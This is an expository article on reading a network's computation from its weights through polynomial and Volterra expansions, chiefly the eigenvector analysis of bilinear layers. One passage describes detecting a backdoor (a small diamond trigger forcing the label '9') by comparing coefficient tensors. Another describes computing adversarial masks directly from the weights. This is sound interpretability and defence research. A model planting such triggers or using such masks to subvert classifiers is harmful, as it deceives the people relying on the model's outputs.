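# Reading a neural network's computation from its weights with polynomial and Volterra expansions

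## Networks written as sums of products of their inputs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It multiplies its inputs by stored constants (the weights) and passes the results through a few simple nonlinear operations. A polynomial expansion rewrites that function as the sum of a constant, multiples of single inputs, and multiples of products of two or more inputs. The expansion is exact and finite for a few kinds of network, but only approximate for most networks in use. In both cases, a researcher can calculate the constants in the expansion from the weights and use them to see which inputs act together on which outputs.

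Most of the current interest in these expansions comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained network. Part of the motive is safety, since a model may contain behaviour that no test has triggered. The number of terms in an expansion grows very fast, so in practice people read the first few and discard the rest. The method's value therefore depends on how much they can justifiably conclude about the whole network from those few terms.

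### The parts of a network

The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, applies an activation function $\sigma$ separately to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix $P$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = P\,\sigma(Wx + b)$$

Each entry of $\sigma(Wx+b)$ is a hidden unit, or neuron, and $b$ is a vector of constants, the biases. The activation function $\sigma$ keeps the two matrices from collapsing into one linear map. Common choices are ReLU, which is $\max(0,z)$; GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$; and Swish, which multiplies $z$ by a smooth step between 0 and 1. None of these is a polynomial. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) describes the resulting difficulty. A ReLU layer multiplies each weighted sum by either one or zero, and the only general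 way to find out which is to run the input through the layer.

A gated linear unit (GLU) computes two linear maps of the input, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two elementwise (the symbol $\odot$):

$$\text{GLU}(x) = P\big((Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\big)$$

Dauphin and colleagues introduced these units in 2017 for convolutional networks (*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, 2026). In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several versions in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. He offered no explanation for why gating helps and credited "divine benevolence". One version, SwiGLU, which uses Swish as its nonlinear function, became standard in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

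Leaving out $\sigma$ gives a bilinear layer. Each hidden unit is then the product of two weighted sums of the inputs, so every output is exactly quadratic in the input. This change hurts performance surprisingly little. Shazeer trained otherwise identical models, with equal numbers of parameters, to fill in missing stretches of text. Their log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with the bilinear layer and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Those models were small, and Sharkey knew of no evidence on whether bilinear layers stay competitive at larger scales.

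An MLP inside a transformer works on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while attention moves information between tokens. For each pair of positions, an attention head applies one linear map to the first token's vector and another to the second's, and takes the dot product of the results as a score. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their total, giving weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average a third linear map of the token vectors. The scores are quadratic in the input, but the exponentials and the division are not polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a polynomial substitute that drops the softmax and multiplies two sets of scores. Each of the two scores contributes two factors of the input and the vectors they weight contribute one, so every term has five factors.

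The residual stream, a running sum with one vector per token, joins these parts. Each vector starts as the embedding that represents its token, and every layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output back. Because of this addition, a stack of layers can be written as a product of brackets, and multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path from input to output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did this for transformers with only attention layers, without expanding the attention weights. They had much less success with MLPs. Sharkey's note showed that the same expansion works when the MLP is bilinear.

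### A network expanded by hand

A polynomial is a finite sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of inputs. The degree of a term is the number of factors in the product, counting repeats, and the degree of the polynomial is the largest degree among its terms. The interaction order of a term is the number of different inputs in it. For example, $x_1 \cdot x_1 \cdot x_2$ has degree 3 and interaction order 2.

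Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and squaring as its activation function:

$$h_1 = (x_1 + 2x_2)^2, \qquad h_2 = (x_1 - x_2 + 1)^2, \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Multiplying out the squares gives

$$h_1 = x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + 4x_2^2$$
$$h_2 = x_1^2 - 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2 + 2x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$$

and subtracting gives

$$y = -1 - 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2 + 3x_2^2$$

Both hidden units respond to $x_1^2$, but their contributions cancel in the output. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network's output contains an $x_1^2$ term.

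The coefficient tensor of a given degree is the array that holds all the coefficients of that degree. Here the degree-0 array is the single number $-1$, the degree-1 array is the vector $(-2, 2)$, and the degree-2 array is a matrix:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The coefficient 6 of $x_1x_2$ appears as two threes because $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same product, and the convention is to split the coefficient evenly between them. At degree 3 and above, the convention likewise requires that reordering an entry's indices leave its value unchanged. Without this convention, one function would have many coefficient tensors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues stress that symmetric tensors and polynomials correspond one to one. Different weights, however, can produce the same function. For example, replacing $x_1 + 2x_2$ by $-x_1 - 2x_2$ in the first hidden unit changes two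 weights but leaves both the function and $Q$ unchanged.

In a bilinear layer, the degree-2 array for a chosen output direction is called the interaction matrix because it shows how each pair of inputs contributes to that output. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis of these layers on this matrix.

The interaction between two inputs can be defined without algebra. Miller, Vildavski and Norcia (2008), in *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System*, measure it by stimulating both inputs at once and subtracting the responses to each alone. In the toy network, switching on both inputs gives $y = 8$, switching on only the first gives $-3$, only the second gives $4$, and neither gives $-1$. Subtracting the baseline of $-1$ from the other outputs gives a joint effect of $9$ and separate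 effects of $-2$ and $5$. The interaction is therefore $9 - (-2) - 5 = 6$, which is the coefficient of $x_1x_2$.

### Inputs spread over time, space or text

Engineers met the same idea in systems whose output depends on a history of inputs. Write $u(t)$ for the input at step $t$ and $y(t)$ for the output. The Volterra series is

$$y(t) = h_0 + \sum_{i} h_1(i)\,u(t-i) + \sum_{i,j} h_2(i,j)\,u(t-i)\,u(t-j) + \sum_{i,j,k} h_3(i,j,k)\,u(t-i)\,u(t-j)\,u(t-k) + \dots$$

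where the sums run over delays of zero steps or more. The arrays $h_n$ are the Volterra kernels. They are coefficient tensors with delays for indices: $h_2(0,3)$ measures how the present input and the input three steps ago act together. The same kernels serve at every $t$, on the assumption that the system itself does not change over time. (The engineering literature calls $n$ the order of the kernel. It is the degree, since the same input may appear twice.)

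The Volterra series goes back to the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra in the early 1900s. Dupire and Tissot-Daguette (2023), in *Functional Expansions*, reconstruct the reasoning behind it. If the input signal is sampled at finitely many moments, the output becomes an ordinary function of finitely many numbers and can be Taylor-expanded around the zero signal. As the spacing between samples shrinks to zero, the sums in this expansion become integrals, and the kernels are derivatives of the output with respect to the input at one moment, at two moments, and so on.

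The index doesn't have to be time. In *Conquering the CNN Over-Parameterization Dilemma*, Roheda and Krim (2020) index over video frames and pixel offsets, and point out that the linear term is then much like a convolutional layer. For a language model, the index is the position in the text. Each input is then a vector, so a kernel needs an index for the component as well as one for the position. The assumption that the kernels don't change is also less likely to hold, because it requires the model to encode only the distance between two tokens and not where they are in the text.

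Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, proved the classic result that a finite Volterra series can approximate, to any accuracy, any system that has fading memory and whose behaviour does not change over time. A system has fading memory if two input signals that were close in the recent past produce outputs that are close now, whatever the signals did long ago. The chosen accuracy holds at all times for every input signal that stays within a fixed bound (in continuous time the signal must also not change too fast). In discrete time the approximating series is a polynomial in the last $M$ inputs, for some large enough $M$.

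Their counterexample is a peak-hold device, which outputs the highest value its input has ever reached. After a single pulse of height one, its output rises from zero to one and stays there. The output of any finite Volterra series starts at its constant $h_0$ and returns toward $h_0$ long after the pulse, so it must be wrong by at least one half at some point. Boyd and Chua noted in a conference paper of the same year, *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (1985), that fading memory covers a very wide class of circuits but leaves out those with "truly nonlinear behavior".

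The theorem gives no limit on the degree or on $M$, and Boyd and Chua knew of no general procedure for finding the approximation from measurements of inputs and outputs. But when the weights are known, kernels can be computed from them, as Wray and Green (1994) did for a neural network in *Calculation of the Volterra kernels of non-linear dynamic systems*. A system that the theorem covers may still have no exact Volterra series. An amplifier that clips at a threshold has none, because a Volterra series that is linear for small inputs is linear for all inputs. Similarly, a ReLU network is exactly linear around almost any input, so its Taylor expansion there stops at degree 1 and contains no interactions, however many the network computes elsewhere.

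### How many coefficients there are

A polynomial in $d$ inputs with all terms up to degree $n$ has

$$\binom{d+n}{n}$$

coefficients for each output. To see why, add the constant 1 to the list of inputs. Every term of degree up to $n$ is then a product of exactly $n$ factors, padded with ones where necessary, and the formula counts the ways to pick $n$ items from $d+1$ kinds when repeats are allowed and order does not matter. For the toy network it gives 6, of which one (the coefficient of $x_1^2$) happened to be zero.

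The count below is for vectors of 768 numbers per token, the width of Shazeer's models and a common one for small transformers.

| Highest degree | Coefficients per output | Storage at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 769 | 3 kilobytes |
| 2 | 296,065 | 1.2 megabytes |
| 4 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 59 gigabytes |
| 8 | about 3 × 10¹⁸ | 13 exabytes |

These terms are all for a single output at a single token position. Sorting them by interaction order does not help, because with 768 inputs to choose from, few terms repeat an input. About 92 percent of the terms in the last row multiply eight different inputs.

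This growth held Volterra methods back in their original field. Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, write that it had confined them to rather low-dimensional and weakly nonlinear systems. An experimenter with an unknown system has to estimate every coefficient from data. Someone who has a network's weights is better off, because the coefficients are far from independent. One of Shazeer's bilinear layers has about 4.7 million weights, which determine all of the roughly 227 million distinct quadratic coefficients of its 768 outputs. It therefore makes sense to keep a large coefficient tensor in factored form, as a set of small tensors joined along shared indices, which physicists and numerical analysts call a tensor network. A researcher can then compute with a degree-8 tensor that no computer could write out, but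 still can't read through its entries.

### Reading weights instead of studying activations

Most interpretability research works from activations, the values inside a network while it processes data. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) distinguish activation-based methods, which study how a model responds to inputs, from weight-based methods, which inspect the weights directly. They study the attention heads of the image model CLIP. An earlier method ran a large image collection such as ImageNet through the model and matched each head's outputs to words. Gentile and colleagues instead take the matrix that determines what a head copies from one place to another, split it into its main directions, and match those directions to words without running any images through the model.

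The dominant activation-based tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The usual pipelines then infer what a feature means from the inputs that activate it (Liu and Deng, 2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*). Such findings are limited by the dataset, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) raises doubts about how well they hold for inputs unlike those sampled. Pearce and colleagues add that these methods describe which features are present but don't explain how the network forms them.

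What we learn from a network's coefficients does not depend on which inputs somebody sampled. If the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is 6, it is 6 for every input. If two networks have the same symmetric coefficient tensors, they compute the same function everywhere. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues require this "dataset independence" of any good measure of whether two networks are alike. They have in mind backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained a classifier of house-number photographs to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. Comparing outputs on clean photographs did not reveal the change, but comparing coefficient tensors, which requires no photographs, revealed it and traced it to the output for 9.

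There are two reasons to be cautious about reading a network's computation from its weights. First, most raw weights can't be interpreted individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be in transformers trained to have very few of them, but almost none can be in ordinary dense models. The analysis therefore has to start from something derived from the weights, such as coefficients or their main components. Second, this work is new for language models. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) lists only a handful of very recent papers that analyse this kind of structure.

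The more serious reason is that a term with a large coefficient can have little effect on the output. A term contributes its coefficient times the product of its inputs, so if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never both nonzero in practice, the term $6x_1x_2$ is always zero. Sharkey makes the same point about bilinear layers, where the directions that dominate a layer's output depend on the inputs as well as the weights. The coefficients determine what a network would do on any given input, but which of them matter in ordinary use depends on the data, so ranking them by size requires an assumption about the data. Even the comparison that detected the backdoor makes one, since it weighs coefficients as if the inputs were independent Gaussian noise.

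### Two ways to cut an expansion short

Degree truncation drops every term above a chosen degree. Truncating the toy network at degree 1 leaves $-1 - 2x_1 + 2x_2$, which gives $-1$ at the input $(1,1)$, where the full network gives 8. The remaining coefficients are correct, but truncation removes any effect that depends on several inputs in combination, however large its coefficient.

A polynomial approximant, by contrast, is a polynomial of fixed degree fitted to the network over some distribution of inputs, and its coefficients shift to compensate for the terms it leaves out. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, the best linear fit to the toy network is $2 - 2x_1 + 2x_2$. The constant changes from $-1$ to 2 because it absorbs the average of $3x_2^2$, which is 3. The usual score for such a fit is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared error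 divided by the variance of the network's output. The FVU of this linear fit is 54/62, or 87 percent.

Rank truncation keeps the degree and simplifies the coefficient tensor. Any symmetric matrix splits into components, each an eigenvalue times the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. For the matrix $Q$ above,

$$6x_1x_2 + 3x_2^2 \approx 4.85\,(0.53x_1 + 0.85x_2)^2 - 1.85\,(0.85x_1 - 0.53x_2)^2$$

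up to rounding. Rank truncation keeps the components with the largest eigenvalues, in this case the first. Pearce and colleagues do this with the interaction matrices of image classifiers and find that a handful of components preserves nearly all the accuracy.

In the toy network, rank truncation works well at $(1,1)$, where it gives 8.2 instead of 8. At $(2,-1)$ it gives $-6.8$ instead of $-16$, which is slightly worse than discarding the quadratic part altogether. The error is large because this input lies almost exactly along the dropped component, the one with the smaller eigenvalue, and squaring magnifies that component's contribution. Truncation also changes every coefficient of degree 2. For example, the remaining component contains $1.34x_1^2$ when expanded, but the network has no $x_1^2$ term.

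Keeping the largest eigenvalues of a matrix gives its best approximation at each rank, but this does not carry over to tensors of degree 3 and above. The natural counterpart is a sum of rank-one tensors, each built from one vector per index. Tarasov and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of such pieces is NP-hard, and that for some tensors a best approximation with a given number of pieces does not exist. A researcher who wants a readably short description that keeps the high-degree terms must therefore choose how to split the tensor, and different choices can give different "main" components for the same network.

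## Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

To find the coefficients of a bilinear layer, $(Wx)\odot(Vx)$, Sharkey multiplied out a single hidden unit $a$:

$$\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)_a = \Big(\sum_i W_{ai}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j V_{aj}x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} W_{ai}V_{aj}\,x_ix_j$$

The products $B_{aij} = W_{ai}V_{aj}$ form a three-way array called the bilinear tensor. The first index identifies the hidden unit, and the other two identify the pair of inputs.

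Interpretability researchers rarely care about single entries of $x$. They care about features, meaning directions in activation space that stand for something, such as "this word is a negation". Suppose the input is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $s_i$. Then

$$(Wx)\odot(Vx) = \sum_{i,j} s_i s_j\,(Wd_i)\odot(Vd_j)$$

so every pair of features contributes a fixed vector, scaled by the product of the two strengths. If three features are active, a researcher can work out six pairs (each feature with itself, and each with the other two) and add them up. A ReLU layer allows no such sum. Whether a hidden unit is on depends on all the active features together, so a third feature can change what the first two do jointly.

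Sharkey hoped this would get around the problem that networks may represent exponentially many features, too many to list. The rules for building features out of pairs might still be few enough to study. The note presents this as speculation and contains no experiments.

### One output direction at a time

Pearce and colleagues reduce the bilinear tensor to a matrix by choosing a direction in the layer's output. In a digit classifier, a natural choice is the set of weights that turns the output into the score for "5". Let $p_a$ be the weight of hidden unit $a$ in the chosen direction, and let $W_a$ and $V_a$ be the $a$-th rows of the two matrices, written as column vectors. The output along that direction is

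$$f(x) = \sum_a p_a\,(W_a\cdot x)(V_a\cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_a p_a\,W_aV_a^\top$$

and $Q$ is the interaction matrix.

This $Q$ is usually not symmetric, but the output depends on $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ only through their sum. Replacing $Q$ with its symmetric part $\tfrac12(Q+Q^\top)$ splits that sum evenly, as in the toy network, and leaves the function unchanged.

The symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length one, and in terms of these

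$$f(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern over the inputs. For each pattern, the layer measures how well the input matches it, squares the result and multiplies by the eigenvalue. The sum of these terms over all the eigenvectors is the layer's exact output, and it contains no products of different patterns. Because of the square, matching a pattern has the same effect as matching its negative. Pearce and colleagues compare this to an exclusive or, because matching either the positive or the negative part of the pattern gives a large value, while matching both cancels out.

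*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes the interaction matrices as Hessians (matrices of second derivatives). The Hessian of $x^\top Qx$ is $2Q$ at every input, so the choice of expansion point doesn't matter. For most other networks, the second derivatives vary with the input.

### Half of an AND

The smallest interesting case has two inputs and one hidden unit, with $W_a = (1,0)$ and $V_a = (0,1)$, so that $f = x_1x_2$. For inputs that are 0 or 1, this is a logical AND. The interaction matrix after symmetrising is

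$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$, with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Written in these terms,

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{4} - \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

Suppose a researcher looking for what switches this output on keeps only the positive eigenvector.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Full output $x_1x_2$ | Positive eigenvector only |
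|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The truncated version responds even when only one input is active. Its output is the same at $(2,0)$ as at $(1,1)$, so it no longer distinguishes one strong input from two moderate ones. In the full network, the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue prevents this by subtracting an amount that grows with the difference between the inputs. Sorting the eigenvalues by size wouldn't have helped, because the two are equal in magnitude.

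This is the normal condition of a bilinear hidden unit. Taken alone, with $p_a = 1$, unit $a$ has at most two nonzero eigenvalues,

$$\tfrac12\big(W_a\cdot V_a \pm \|W_a\|\,\|V_a\|\big)$$

and they have opposite signs unless $W_a$ and $V_a$ are parallel. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal in size, and unrelated vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. An interaction matrix sums many such units, and the sum can have a very different spectrum. Whether a trained layer has a few dominant eigenvectors, and whether they come in pairs that have to be read together, can only be settled by looking.

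### Biases, and layers with no obvious output direction

Without biases the layer has only terms of degree 2, so it gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. Adding bias vectors $b$ and $c$ gives

$$(Wx+b)\odot(Vx+c) = Wx\odot Vx + \big(c\odot Wx + b\odot Vx\big) + b\odot c$$

Biases in a bilinear layer add both linear and constant terms to its output, whereas a bias inside an ordinary layer's activation function only shifts that function's input. The eigenvector method still works if we append 1 to the input and append $b$ to $W$ and $c$ to $V$ as extra columns, because the layer is then purely quadratic in the longer input. Each linear coefficient is split equally between the last row and last column of the interaction matrix, and the constant is in the bottom-right corner.

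Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance. They also noticed that models with biases often don't learn to use them. Instead, the layer computes a quadratic combination of inputs that is nearly constant on the training data and uses it as the bias. This can mislead anyone reading the coefficients, because the combination looks like an interaction between inputs but acts as a constant.

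Sharkey suggested higher-order singular value decomposition for cases where nobody knows which output direction to study. Pearce and colleagues use a simple form of it. They flatten the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then take its singular value decomposition. This gives a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix that can be split into eigenvectors as before. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the top direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The next direction sorted digits by the slant of their top stroke. Directions further down the list were harder to describe. Overall, they found the results no easier to interpret than those from analyzing one digit at a time, but they expect the technique to be more useful in models with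 many output classes.

### Digits and clothes

The main image experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Each classifier had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear classification head, so each of the ten classes already had an output direction. Because the embedding is linear, an eigenvector can be mapped back to the pixels and displayed as an image.

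For the digits, the top positive eigenvector of a class usually looked like the whole digit or one of its characteristic strokes. For clothing, the top eigenvectors matched edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were far from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke at two different heights, and the next two matched the bottom curve. The negative eigenvectors mostly matched evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

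These pictures depend on how the network was trained. In classifiers trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the border of the image. Adding random noise to the training images removed these stray pixels from the patterns and made them look more like digits. An appendix separates the effects of noise and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Noise concentrated each pattern on fewer pixels but increased the number of eigenvectors that mattered, while weight decay reduced that number.

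To test how stable the patterns are, Pearce and colleagues trained each size of model five times and compared the top eigenvectors. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was between 0.8 and 0.9, and tended to be higher for larger models. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the workshop paper that preceded this work, the best matches between models of the same size reached about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors of each digit. A model of width 30 still matched one of width 300 with a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6.

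The workshop paper's classifier stayed within one percentage point of its full accuracy when truncated to ten eigenvectors per digit, and the later paper reports a drop of only 0.01 percent with a handful of eigenvectors. But accuracy can stay high even when the scores change a good deal, because the right digit only has to outscore the other nine on images that resemble the training set.

In the workshop paper's model, the three images that most strongly activated the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The first negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so it probably offsets the positive eigenvector's response to 4s. A researcher who looked only at the positive eigenvector would wrongly expect the network to confuse 4s with 1s.

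Negative eigenvectors can also decide a classification. Pearce and colleagues describe a badly drawn 5 that activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The classifier still chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for the other digits.

### A hidden rule and a handmade attack

In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged interpretability researchers to work out the secret rule by which a network labels MNIST images "true" or "false". The label depends on how similar the image is to one picture of a 1, or to that picture with black and white reversed. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the original puzzle using several methods, the training data and a hint.

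The eigenvector method doesn't apply to Casper's network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same labels. For the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs, they found a single large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector encoded the labelling rule. The positive part of the eigenvector matched the target picture and the negative part matched the reversed picture. Because the input's projection onto the eigenvector is squared, a match with either picture pushed the output towards "true". Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit quirks of the training images, and they disappeared under stronger regularisation. This was also the only task where biases clearly helped, because the network needed a threshold for how closely an image had to match.

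The method succeeds clearly here, but the task suits it and the answer was already public. The rule, "similar to this picture or to its negative", is very nearly a squared dot product, which is exactly what one eigenvector computes. The result shows that the method can recover a quadratic rule from weights alone, but a rule that required three conditions at once would have no such eigenvector.

The second test was whether the eigenvectors could be used to control the network. An adversarial mask is a fixed pattern that, added to any image, pushes the classifier toward a chosen wrong answer. Researchers usually find one by running the network many times and adjusting the pattern. Pearce and colleagues computed theirs directly from the weights, without training or forward passes.

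A mask that raises one digit's score when added to an image can be computed from the pseudoinverse of a matrix of the top ten positive eigenvectors. Each mask has a dot product of 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. Adding an eigenvector for "3" directly to the image would not have worked well, because eigenvectors of different digits overlap and it would have raised several scores at once. The mask for "3" doesn't look like a 3, but it lowered accuracy far more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled and raised the share of images misread as 3s, even in a model trained with noise as a defence.

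They then built masks for an unregularised model using only the outer edge of the image, where pixels are active in fewer than 1 percent of samples, and these masks also worked. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the safety motive for reading weights. Ordinary test images rarely activate those pixels, so a high test score gives almost no information about how the model handles them, but their weights can be inspected as easily as any others.

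### A circuit for "not"

In the middle of a language model there are no classes to supply output directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which they trained on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers. Write $\tilde B_{cij}$ for the bilinear tensor re-expressed in these features, so that each entry gives the joint effect of input features $i$ and $j$ on output feature $c$. The activation of the output feature is then

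$$z_c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i,j}\tilde B_{cij}\,z_iz_j\Big)$$

The model was a six-layer transformer of about 33 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In its fourth layer, Pearce and colleagues found two output features that point in almost opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both activate on words like "not" and "never". One makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, and the other makes words such as "bad" and "hurt" more likely. They named the features *not-good* and *not-bad*, after the phrase each helps to produce.

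The interactions behind the *not-good* feature form an AND gate. Input features for negation have large positive interactions with input features that promote negative words, while interactions within each group are small. Either group alone therefore has little effect, but together they flip the prediction from negative words to positive ones.

Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest and resemble the equal and opposite eigenvalues of $x_1x_2$. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally and so has almost no net effect, while sentiment together with negation activates mainly the positive one. Truncating to rank one by the usual rule, which keeps the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, would leave only the negative term, $-0.66\,(v\cdot x)^2$. Because this term can never be positive, a researcher who kept only it would wrongly conclude that no input activates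 the feature.

With both eigenvectors, the approximation had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation over all inputs, and 0.76 over the inputs where the feature was active. After the best possible rescaling, the two eigenvectors therefore account for 44 and 58 percent of the variance (the squares of the correlations). They capture the gist of the computation but miss much of its detail. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit by hand.

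### How low the rank really is

To see whether the negation circuit was typical, Pearce and colleagues approximated many output features in three bilinear transformers, at about two thirds of each model's depth. One was the TinyStories model, and the other two, with 162 and 335 million parameters, were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of around 0.65 with the true activation, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. They computed these correlations only on inputs where the feature was active, because small activations are mostly noise.

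That restriction may inflate the figures, as the example of $x_1x_2$ shows. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, the truncated AND $(x_1+x_2)^2/4$ has a correlation of 0.71 with the full product over all inputs, but 0.94 over only the inputs where the product is positive. The truncated function treats one strong input like two moderate ones, and the resulting errors fall largely on inputs where the true output is zero or negative, which the restricted measure leaves out. Features in language models are much sparser than normal variables, so these numbers don't carry over directly. Still, a high correlation on active inputs is weak evidence that a truncated feature stays inactive when it should.

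The low rank also depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation of the two-eigenvector fit | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

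The transformer's weights stayed the same, but changing the output directions more than tripled the mean correlation. In the less trained autoencoders, some features were approximated well and others badly, and longer training moved features from the second group to the first. Pearce and colleagues suspect a hidden transition near convergence. The usual measure of an autoencoder's quality barely changed, so a researcher relying on it could not tell whether a feature's interaction matrix was complicated because of the model or because the autoencoder was undertrained.

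### What an eigenvector need not mean

The first limitation the paper lists is that the method depends on a choice of output directions. In a shallow classifier these come from the weights, but in a deep model they come from an autoencoder trained on a dataset. Choosing a direction therefore brings back some of the dependence on data that the method was supposed to remove. A behaviour that never occurred in the autoencoder's training data may have no direction of its own to analyse.

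An eigenvector also may not have a single meaning. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, one eigenvector for the digit 1 contained strokes of one slant in its positive part and of another slant in its negative part. Squaring removes the sign, so the output doesn't show which slant an input matched. The same researchers studied what makes the word "swim" likely in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories. They used the output direction for "swim" minus the average for nine other verbs, because "swim" alone brought up grammatical patterns that fit any verb. Several eigenvectors were easy to describe, such as one that responded to sea creatures as the subject of the sentence and a negative one that responded to water nobody swims in, like rain, puddles and baths. However, the top positive eigenvector combined phrases like "love to" with talk of putting on clothes. Both make "swim" more likely, but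 for different reasons, since talk of clothes can lead to "swimsuit", which begins with "swim".

The third problem is that the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix are perpendicular, while a network's features need not be. Suppose a layer computes the sum of the squared dot products of its input with two overlapping patterns $d_1$ and $d_2$ of equal length. The interaction matrix is $d_1d_1^\top + d_2d_2^\top$, and its eigenvectors are proportional to $d_1+d_2$ and $d_1-d_2$, so neither matches one of the original patterns. Pearce and colleagues expect this to matter most for high-rank interaction matrices, and they suggest replacing the eigenvectors with a sparse dictionary that allows overlap.

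In shallow language models, single interactions can sometimes be read without using eigenvectors. When a bilinear layer follows one attention layer, its input at each position is the sum of the current token and attention's output from earlier tokens. Expanding the product gives terms that pair the current token with itself, the current token with an earlier one, and earlier tokens with each other. *Weight-based Decomposition* used the terms pairing the current token with an earlier one to study when the model opens or closes a quotation. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired an earlier verb like "say" or "shout" with a comma or colon as the current token.

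### Follow-up work by other groups

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, repeated the eigenvector procedure on both image collections and again found recognisable digits and clothes. They wanted to fix what they saw as a weakness of bilinear layers. In their comparison, averaged over five runs, a bilinear classifier nearly matched one using GELU on digits (97.8 against 97.9 percent) but did worse on clothing (84.6 against 86.8 percent). They put a mild nonlinearity back into the gate to flatten large values, which closed most of the gap on clothing. The top eigenvectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to those of the bilinear layer. But with that gate the layer is no longer quadratic, so its eigenvectors describe the weights and only approximate the output.

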